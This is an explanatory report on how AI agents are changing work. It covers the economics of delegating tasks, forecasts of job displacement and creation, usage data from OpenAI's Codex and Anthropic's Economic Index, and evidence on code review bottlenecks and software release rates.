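The calculation leaves out the agent's fee and any errors that the check misses. If the worker costs $30 an hour, the 12 minutes saved are worth $6, so an agent that costs more than $6 per attempt is not worth using. If one task in twenty contains a hidden mistake that later takes four hours to fix, that adds an average of 12 minutes per task, which eliminates the agent's advantage over the assistant. The tasks the agent fails are also probably harder than average, so redoing them may take longer than an hour.

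### Whether cheaper work means more work

In the example with 28 minutes, each task takes 30% less human time than the 40 minutes it took with the assistant. A team that completes 100 tasks a week would need about 47 hours instead of 67. For total hours to stay the same, the team would have to complete about 43% more tasks (40/28 times as many).

Whether customers want 43% more depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Suppose, for simplicity, that labour is the only cost and that competition forces the firm to pass on all of its savings. The price then falls by 30%, with the following results:

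| Elasticity | Change in output | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | 0 |
| 2 | +104% | +43% |

With these assumptions, hours fall if the elasticity is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. In practice, the elasticity usually has to be higher than 1 to keep hours constant. If labour makes up half of the price and other costs stay the same, the price falls by only 15%, and the elasticity has to be about 2.2. If the firm keeps the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall, so customers have no reason to buy more.

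Demand for bank reconciliations is surely inelastic. A company needs one a month for each account and won't want more if they become cheaper. Demand for software may be much more elastic, since most organisations can think of programs they would like but can't afford. Tawil quotes the economist David Autor's view that demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless", but doubts that companies would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, agricultural productivity grew so much faster than demand that employment in farming collapsed.

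That collapse did not cause permanent mass unemployment, because people spent less of their income on food and more on other things, and producing those things required workers. Total employment can therefore grow even when hours in one occupation fall. The outcome with AI depends on whether displaced workers can do the new work and whether machines will be able to do it too.

### How soon, and how many new jobs?

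Tawil reduces the public debate about AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will reliably complete many work tasks, and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. People who seem to disagree about the whole future of work often disagree about only one of these questions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects reliable AI soon and doubts that enough new jobs will follow. In January 2026 he wrote that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Anton Korinek says labour could become "optional for the economy" if companies build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work.

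Their case is strongest on the breadth and speed of the change. Earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular industries and left obvious work for people, such as loading materials or operating the machine. Weavers who lost their work to the mechanised loom suffered badly, but other kinds of work were growing. AI threatens junior lawyers, analysts and programmers at the same time, so they could not easily move into one another's occupations. It is also improving quickly at the things it does badly. By March 2026, experts judged GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's on 83% of a sample of GDPval tasks. In the task-based model, the fear is that AI will learn new tasks about as fast as firms invent them, so reinstatement never catches up with displacement.

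The main objection is that this requires pessimistic answers to both questions within a few years. A high score on GDPval does not show that an employer can remove the job, and the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard in November 2026. Korinek's argument avoids much of this objection because it concerns AI far more capable than today's, but for the same reason it is little help in predicting the next five years. Many jobs also involve physical work or personal contact, and if AI makes other things cheap, people will have more to spend on that work. Amodei would reply that a displaced analyst can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician, which is a serious point about the transition even if total employment eventually recovers.

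Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* they put AI's transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Their best argument is that unreliability and the need to reorganise work would slow adoption even if AI kept improving. If a model is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, a person may still have to check everything. Firms also have to connect old computer systems, rewrite procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings around it.

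Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, also belongs to this group, and wrote that year that neither theory nor data supported "exuberant forecasts" of AI's effect on productivity. In the task-based model, large gains require a lot of automation. If AI takes over tasks that account for 5% of all costs and does them 30% more cheaply, the whole economy saves only about 1.5%. Labour demand could still fall if AI is a "so-so technology", one that displaces people without saving much money.

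This group may be wrong to compare AI with electricity. A firm that wants to use agents already has the computers and internet connection, and can often start with a subscription. Software developers were routinely using agents little more than a year after the first preview of Claude Code. New companies can build around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals, so the pace does not depend only on how quickly old firms adapt. Some of the evidence for the patient view has also weakened. Tawil's report, published in April, cites low scores on the Remote Labor Index as a sign of AI's limits, but the best score had almost quadrupled by July. Checking costs and liability are still good reasons to expect delays outside software, though perhaps of years rather than decades.

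Autor is more hopeful about the second question and leaves the first largely open. Tawil groups him with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan among the "excited", but calls him a conditional optimist because Autor describes his view as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". Autor argues that AI could let people without elite training do more expert work and so rebuild middle-class jobs. For example, a nurse with a good diagnostic assistant might do some of the work that now requires a doctor.

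There is strong historical evidence that new kinds of work emerge. About 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises research by Autor and colleagues, explains that new work pays more because few people yet have the expertise it needs. It adds that governments can encourage such work. Building plants during the Second World War, for example, seems to have helped local people into better-paid, more specialised jobs. Tawil also cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted new industrial machines between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines mainly to make new products.

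Autor's hope depends on AI that works *with* people, so the shift from assistants to agents threatens it. The nurse gains if the AI gives advice and she carries out the treatment. If an agent can diagnose the patient and arrange the treatment, the hospital may not need her expertise. Opening expert work to more people also tends to lower its pay, according to Autor's work with Thompson. Wider access may be good for patients and the people who get in, but less so for those who already do the work. Autor's proposals therefore need employers, or governments that influence them, to choose uses of AI that keep people involved, even where full delegation is cheaper.

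### Forecasts as of December 2026

Employers expect the number of jobs to grow. For *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,500 large employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies. From their answers, it projects that the world will gain 217 million jobs and lose 128 million by 2032, a net gain of 89 million, or 6% of today's employment. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) had projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million losses by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Expected losses grew proportionally more than expected gains between the two reports, though the reports cover different periods.

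AI accounts for only 0.4 million of the net increase in jobs. Employers name it as the largest single cause of both new and lost jobs, but the two almost cancel out. 中财网's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the rounded totals as 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced. Growing working-age populations add 11.2 million jobs, and trends in climate and energy add 10.1 million.

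Other forecasts are much more alarming. AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy* reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, told a Fortune conference in Macau on 2 December that AI would displace well over 40% of jobs, more than he had predicted in 2019. The World Economic Forum's figures imply that AI will displace a little over 1% of today's jobs by 2032. Academic economists' expectations are closer to those of the employers. In a survey Tawil cites, the economists expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but did not expect dramatically different economic outcomes.

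Lee's and Amodei's figures are for jobs that AI displaces, before counting any new ones, while 89 million is a net figure for all causes. Different definitions can't fully explain the gap between 1% and 40%, though. Employers know their own plans better than outsiders do, so they are a reasonable guide to the next year or two. They are less well placed to predict what agents will be able to do in 2032, and a survey of large existing firms will miss new competitors that use few staff. Benjamin Todd also found that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress. But someone who correctly forecasts what AI can do may still be wrong about employment, and neither Lee's 40% nor Amodei's half comes with a model of how firms would adopt agents or what displaced workers would do next.

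The World Economic Forum's report is optimistic about the total number of jobs, but it supports one part of Amodei's argument. Employers expect the largest losses among cashiers, stock clerks and administrative assistants, and the largest gains in farming, construction, nursing and food service. Of the jobs most similar to a declining one, 44% are also in decline, and about six in ten routes into a growing job require a move to a different kind of work. Employers also think 14% of workers will need training by 2032 but probably won't get it.

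## How far have workers and firms moved from asking to delegating?

Forecasts about agents and jobs depend on how quickly people delegate work to agents, and usage records now show this fairly directly. By mid-2026, most OpenAI staff and many software developers elsewhere routinely delegated work to agents. Most other people with access to the same models still mainly asked them questions. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic because they hold the records, but both companies benefit when agents look useful.

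### OpenAI's records of Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, up to 11 June 2026. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two, professors at Columbia and Wharton, worked on the study as paid contractors for the company. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the underlying messages are private.

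The study compares three groups. Individual users have personal accounts, free or paid. Organisational users have accounts on OpenAI's business plans. OpenAI's own workers have no limits on how much AI they use and plenty of colleagues to learn from.

AI classifiers, not the researchers, read and labelled people's messages. One classifier sorted requests into software development, other knowledge work and personal use, and each user was assigned their most frequent label over 30 days. Others identified the type of task, inferred people's roles from their job titles and estimated how long an experienced person would need for a request. On a small sample of employees, the first classifier labelled more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers.

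The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. The first two rows of the table below cover everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, and the last two cover only people who used Codex in the previous week.

| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex at all | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
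| Never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used a saved set of instructions | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Comparing Codex with ChatGPT is only a rough way to compare agents with assistants. About 60% of Codex turns used an outside tool, but so did 22% of ChatGPT turns, and some people use Codex just to ask questions about their code.

### Why the share of tokens is so much higher

Output tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model generates. Codex produced most of the tokens in organisations even though fewer than one user in five touched it. The two figures together show how much more text a Codex user generates. If *u* is the share of users who use Codex and *s* is Codex's share of tokens, then

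Codex tokens per Codex user / ChatGPT tokens per active user = s / ((1 − s) × u)

For organisations, this ratio is 0.633 / (0.367 × 0.173), or about 10, so the average Codex user generates about ten times as much text with Codex as the average active user does with ChatGPT. For individual users, the ratio is at least 20.

Heavy users of AI probably took up Codex first, which explains some of the difference. An agent also produces more text for the same job, since it writes commands, edits and tests where a chatbot might write one paragraph. Codex's 63.3% share of tokens therefore doesn't measure the share of work that organisations have delegated.

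Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but on average only 26.8% of each engineer's tokens. The first figure mostly reflects a minority of heavy users, while the second gives every engineer equal weight. The gap is proportionally wider for legal staff, at 17.6% and 1.9%. The per-person averages are the better guide to how many people have changed the way they work.

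### Larger requests and several agents at once

People who use Codex have begun to give it much larger tasks. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests that would take an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. Users were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour of human work in the opening message of a session as in the fourth, so they seem to hand over a large piece of work and then ask for smaller changes.

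These figures come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so they don't cover businesses. They also count users rather than requests, and someone who sends more requests in a month is more likely to include a large one, even if the typical request stays the same size. But with the same mix of requests, the average user would have had to send about fourteen times as many to produce the whole increase. Larger requests, or new users with more ambitious projects, probably explain most of it.

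The number of Codex users has grown fastest among people who are not developers. Developers still make up roughly two-thirds of users in organisations and three-fifths of individual users, based on adding up the study's detailed categories. Finance and accounting workers make up about 1% of each group. Non-developers use Codex for tasks such as writing documents, analysing spreadsheets and drafting messages. Use is rising among both junior and senior staff, and executives and managers devote more of their use to documents and presentations.

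Delegation spread quickly beyond engineers at OpenAI. In January 2026, its engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex, measured by tokens, while its legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. Codex's share of AI work in the legal and recruiting teams reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. The tools improved and the company ran training sessions over the same period, so the study can't separate the effect of better software from that of training.

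Running several agents at once is still common mainly inside OpenAI. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of Codex users there ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time, and most of the rest ran at most two. Across all users, just over 10% run three or more at once at some point in a week. Two agents counted as simultaneous if they worked in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds, which is a low threshold for treating someone as managing a team of agents.

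Running time varies just as much. On 11 June, agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day. For the top 1% of employees, the total was about 71 hours or more, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. That threshold had risen by 88% since early April. The top 1% threshold was lower among outside users, but rose by about 25% in organisations and 50% for individuals. These totals exclude long pauses, when the agent is usually waiting for its user.

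### What tokens and hours leave out

None of these measures shows whether the work was any good. The estimated hours are for the task the user requested, so an eight-hour request counts even if the agent fails or the user discards the result. The estimates are also rough. OpenAI tested the classifier on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 between its estimates and the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The classifier can evidently distinguish easy programming problems from hard ones, but this is little evidence that its estimates are accurate for a contract review or a month-end close.

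Token counts are an even weaker guide. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. These increases don't imply equal increases in completed work. Much of the growth comes from switching to a tool that writes more, and an agent that gets stuck and keeps trying can generate more tokens than one that succeeds immediately.

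Token use is only loosely related to the market value of work, so a firm that judged its staff by token counts would often reward the wrong people. In its *Economic Index* report of June 2026, Anthropic matched Claude conversations to occupations and found that those linked to better-paid work generally used more tokens. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many.

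The same problem arises with Anthropic's workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, adds that this figure excludes fully autonomous agents. With those included, agents' hours had already passed employees' hours in March.

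Six agent hours are not equivalent to six hours of a colleague's work. An agent may finish in minutes a task that would take a person all day, or run all night and produce nothing useful. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein pointed out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs a firm little, so a high rate of use may be a poor target.

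### Automation and augmentation in Claude conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, goes back further than the Codex study and covers more kinds of work. Its researchers have Claude classify samples of conversations without people reading them. They sort the conversations into five types and then into two groups:

| Group | Type | What the user does |
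|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Gives an instruction and takes the result, for example "translate this document" |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Reports back or asks for adjustments while Claude does the task |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work |
| Augmentation | Learning | Asks for an explanation |

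Here "automation" describes the style of a conversation and does not mean that anyone has lost a job or even a task. If the bookkeeper uploads the March statement and the ledger and tells Claude to list the discrepancies, the conversation counts as automation, though the bookkeeper still checks the list and corrects the books. The labels can also understate delegation, since a programmer who discusses each change with an agent may be recorded as augmenting their work even if the agent writes all the code.

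In the first edition of the Index, in February 2025, augmentation made up 57% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation accounted for about half of chat use. Augmentation was 52% of conversations in the January 2026 edition, which used data from November 2025. The trade publication PPC Land reported a slight rise to 53% in February 2026. The share has fluctuated, but on this evidence, people who chat with Claude have become only a little more likely to hand over a whole request.

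Much of the delegation has happened outside the chat window. Businesses and developers can connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests without a person typing them. In the September 2025 report, 77% of business API use followed automation patterns. For instance, a customer service system can send each billing question to Claude with no need for back-and-forth about the answer. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found that automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months.

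Coding has also been moving from chat to the API, which carries the traffic from Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. When people who delegate a lot move to another product, the chat figures no longer include them. Overall delegation could therefore have increased a lot even though the chat figure stayed nearly constant at 52% or 53%.

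In the March report, automation fell sharply in the API data just as Claude Code was growing. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and the Index labels each call as a separate task, so the labels may no longer describe what the user delegated. Another possible reason is that traffic from programmers who give Claude Code feedback has replaced some of the fully unattended traffic in the sample. In either case, the measured fall in automation is compatible with wider use of agents.

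The newest edition, from June 2026, partly avoids the problem by rating how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output. To produce a blog post or article, a typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took one prompt.

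Even in Claude Code, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session, though only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, according to a separate Anthropic analysis. This split is mostly partial delegation on Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's scale.

### Instructions that people write for their agents

Someone who writes standing instructions for an agent probably expects to use it again, whereas a conversation may be a one-off experiment. Codex and similar agents can load these instructions, called skills, whenever a job needs them. A skill might explain how a team formats its monthly report. The share of Codex users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June, though this includes skills that came with the product.

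Many people publish their skills on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, started with 3.8 million skill files collected in July 2026. They removed duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve, files in other languages and those unrelated to work, which left 887,568. They then used a language model to measure how closely each skill's description resembled each of 17,951 tasks in the O*NET database. An occupation's score is

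score = Σ (importance of the task × its average similarity to all the skills)

where the importance weights add up to 1. Computer programmers came first among 748 occupations, with 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Technical writers and production planning clerks were also in the top 20. Oral surgeons came last, with 0.041, and roofers, dental hygienists and bartenders were near the bottom.

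The scores correlated more strongly with estimates of what AI can do than with records of what people discuss with Claude. The rank correlation was 0.56 with a measure of technical capability, 0.47 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and only 0.26 with observed Claude use. Lee and colleagues suggest that people write a skill only where an agent can reliably do the work, because writing one takes effort, while asking a chatbot takes almost none.

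Lee and colleagues also compared their results with a well-known estimate of automation risk from before language models. The high-risk occupations and those with high agent scores had an overlap of 0.33, where 1 would mean identical lists. Two unrelated lists that each contained half of all occupations would overlap by about the same amount, so the old estimate seems uninformative about where people build agents. Lee and colleagues instead present the result as a sharp difference.

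The most surprising finding is that scores rose with wages in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with wages in those that require a master's degree or more. Highly trained professionals may do work that is hard to write down in advance, or they may choose not to write it down because they sell their expertise. Lee and colleagues can't tell which. Physical work may also explain some of the pattern, because five of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are well-paid medical and dental specialities that depend on it. The study's adjustment for exposure to AI should remove part of this effect, but perhaps not all.

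The index is best read as evidence of what early adopters try to delegate. It measures only similarity of wording, so a score of 0.191 for programmers does not mean that they have delegated 19.1% of their work. People who publish on GitHub are unusually technical, and a programmer may write a skill for an analyst's task that no analyst ever uses. The broad results held up on a separate collection of about 53,000 skills from a marketplace run by Manus, but its users are probably early adopters too.

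### Pilots and scaled use

Surveys of firms usually produce much higher adoption figures than usage records, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one team is trying an agent. The 62% in McKinsey's November 2025 survey combined 39% who were still experimenting with agents and 23% who were scaling one up somewhere in the business. No more than 10% were scaling one up in any single business function, such as finance or marketing.

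The figure most relevant to an ordinary accounts department is therefore at most one in ten. "Scaling" does not mean that most of the staff use the agent or that it finishes work alone. McKinsey collected the answers in mid-2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 and later models were released, so the figures almost certainly understate use in December 2026.

In OpenAI's later records, 17.3% of ChatGPT users in organisations that already had a business plan also used Codex. This figure does not include anyone who used only another company's agent. It is also a share of people, not firms. A survey of firms would count a firm with 1,000 ChatGPT users as using agents even if only 173 of them used Codex. The best estimate for mid-2026 is that a large share of firms used agents, but only a minority of their staff did.

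People also use AI for much less than it could do. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* compared exposure scores with observed Claude use. By those scores, language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones, but actual use covered far less. In the data Lee and colleagues took from this research, the typical occupation had an observed score of about zero. This is compatible with the Index's broader claim that 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, because that figure counts every task seen in any edition, however rarely.

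### Why the same models produce different habits

Johnston and colleagues argue that the large differences between their three populations must come mainly from the setting in which people work. If adoption depended only on how capable the models are, people with access to the same models would use them in similar ways.

Fewer than 1% of individual users choose Codex, partly because many people have nothing to delegate. Personal matters account for about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and almost half at weekends, and someone who wants a recipe or advice about sleep doesn't need an agent. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how those people would use agents at work.

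How much people delegate also depends on the product. Among conversations that used Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher for autonomy than chat. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models more often than chat does, but that does not fully explain why people delegate more in them. Claude Code can also keep working where a chat would stop for the user's reply.

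In the March report, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give it a simple instruction and take the result. They more often worked through a task with it, and their conversations succeeded more often. They may have learned where Claude needs help, or moved the easily delegated work to Claude Code. Early adopters also differ from later ones in other ways, so the comparison does not show that people delegate less as they gain experience.

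At work, limited access and unwritten context also hold agents back. Skills can provide some of the context, which may be why custom skills are more common in organisations than among individuals. Managers have to decide which tasks staff may delegate and who reviews the work. Software teams already worked from shared code and routinely reviewed one another's changes.

Johnston and colleagues say that outside organisations now look much as OpenAI did in the second half of 2025, when engineers used agents heavily and other staff lagged behind. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters went from almost no use to heavy use in about four months, partly because experimenting with an agent takes few resources. This suggests that other firms could also change quickly.

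But OpenAI is a poor model for the typical employer. Its staff pay nothing extra for each run, can ask the people who built the tool for help, and work for a company that wants to prove the tool useful. An ordinary accounts department would have to pay for its agents, connect them to the bank and the ledger, and find time for someone to write the instructions on top of the month-end work.

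## What is left for the worker when an agent does the task?

When an agent takes over a task, the worker still has to specify the goal, supply what the agent doesn't know, check the result, get mistakes corrected and answer for the outcome. In software development, where there is the most evidence, this remaining work now limits how much teams deliver. Agents have greatly increased the amount of code people produce, but releases of finished software have grown much less, and reviewers have coped partly by checking each change less closely.

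### The work around the task

The table sets out the main kinds of work that remain, with invented examples from a software team and from the accounts department.

| What remains | A developer whose agent fixes a bug | A bookkeeper whose agent reconciles the March statement |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the goal | Says what the program should do and what counts as fixed | Says which accounts to cover and how large a discrepancy matters |
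| Supplying context | Explains that an important customer relies on the odd behaviour | Mentions that a customer is disputing a bill |
| Dividing the work | Gives one agent the fix and another the tests | Gives each bank account to a separate agent |
| Checking | Reads the new code and tries the program | Opens the invoices behind the largest corrections |
| Correcting | Tells the agent that it has broken the search page | Rejects the reversal of a genuine second payment |
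| Answering for it | Approves the change and gets the call if it fails | Explains the reconciliation to the controller and the auditors |

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, finds that Claude Code users keep most of the planning and leave most of the execution to the agent. A typical session has about four exchanges. Each prompt sets off around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, so the user writes little and has a lot to read.

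Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the same change among users of Cursor's coding agent. After the agent arrived, organisations merged 39% more pull requests, according to a summary on Plushcap. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before they merge it into the product. LeadDev reports that nearly two-thirds of first messages asked the agent to write code, while others asked it to explain an error or draw up a plan. Sarkar suggests that developers may be moving from typing code to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents". Experienced developers were a little more likely to start with a plan, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's code, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*

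The change in follow-up work also appears outside programming. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers an assistant-like product, Search, and an agent, Computer. In sessions that began with nearly identical requests, Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes and Search for 33 seconds. Computer's users then used more of their follow-up messages to check and extend the result, while Search users often had to direct the next step themselves. The rate of dissatisfaction per request was 55% lower with Computer. Comparing similar requests removes much of the difference between tasks, but people may still choose the agent when they want more thorough work.

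Dividing work among several agents is the newest of these duties, and few people outside the AI companies do much of it yet. *The Factory Model*, a practitioner's account, compares it to building a factory that produces the software. The developer starts a project that used to take a weekend and checks on it half an hour later.

### How often people correct their agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. The logs contain every prompt and every agent action, and show which lines of the final code came from a person and which from the agent.

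In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns, while it stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. People therefore supplied many of the missing instructions after seeing a wrong result, when a question at the start might have made the correction unnecessary.

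Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code, which happened in 41% of sessions. They wrote almost no code themselves but still supervised the agent. Although users corrected the agent often, a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions as at least half successful, and human raters gave similar scores on a sample. A few rounds of objections seem to be a normal part of getting a usable result.

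Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects. Some waste is unavoidable, since people throw away their own drafts too, but somebody had to decide which code to discard.

A scanning program found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in code written only by people and 0.15 in code that people and agents wrote together. Joint work also had the lowest AI costs, at a median of $0.92 per 100 lines, compared with $2.71 when the agent wrote everything. The projects people hand over completely may differ from the others, so the comparison doesn't prove that human involvement made the code safer. But the low vulnerability rate for joint work suggests that AI-written code need not be much less secure if a person stays closely involved.

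These developers volunteered to publish their sessions and adopted agents early, so they may be more attentive than most. An office worker with less technical knowledge might correct an agent less often because the mistakes are harder to see.

### What happened when one company doubled its code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers across 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

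The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for other influences using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew further with continued use.

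The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The extra pull requests seem to have been real work. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target by splitting their changes into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance.

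The trouble came at the next stage. Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company handed much of the checking to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
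| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also tripled. By a rough calculation, the number that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

Human review also slowed. Changes labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same developer. So the company absorbed the extra code by letting some of it wait and having people read less of it.

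Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and AI-authored changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence against slow damage, such as a growing body of code that nobody at the company understands.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* found a similar drop in review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was a median of 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that a developer's AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review than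 the same developer's other changes. Reviewers therefore don't seem to skip code because an AI wrote it. The problem is mainly the amount of code, much of which comes from a few very prolific people.

### Why releases grew so much less than code

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what happens later in the process. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers had used three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task independently and report back when it is done.

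The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

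Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review or the decision to launch. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human attention. If both inputs count equally (a simplification made here), output at one stage is

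output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where every quantity starts at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output. The gains shrink again at each later stage where human effort is fixed.

Users appear to be another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either many were not very good, or people need time to discover them.

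Agents may still be useful to companies despite these results. Demirer and colleagues could not observe software that firms build for their own use, where a small program may save time without being released publicly. The estimated 30% is also about what autocomplete (10%) and agents that work alongside the developer (20%) would produce together, so we can infer little from it about how the most independent agents affect releases. The bottleneck can also move, since human effort at the review stage will no longer be fixed if AI reviewers become trustworthy. Demirer's advice, quoted by MIT Sloan, is to "look at where people are spending too much of their time" and see whether AI can help there.

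### METR's slowdown and its update

In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they thought it had made them 20% faster. The 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI, typically Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tools have changed so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date. The gap between that measurement and what people believed is still a good reason to distrust workers' own estimates of the time they save.

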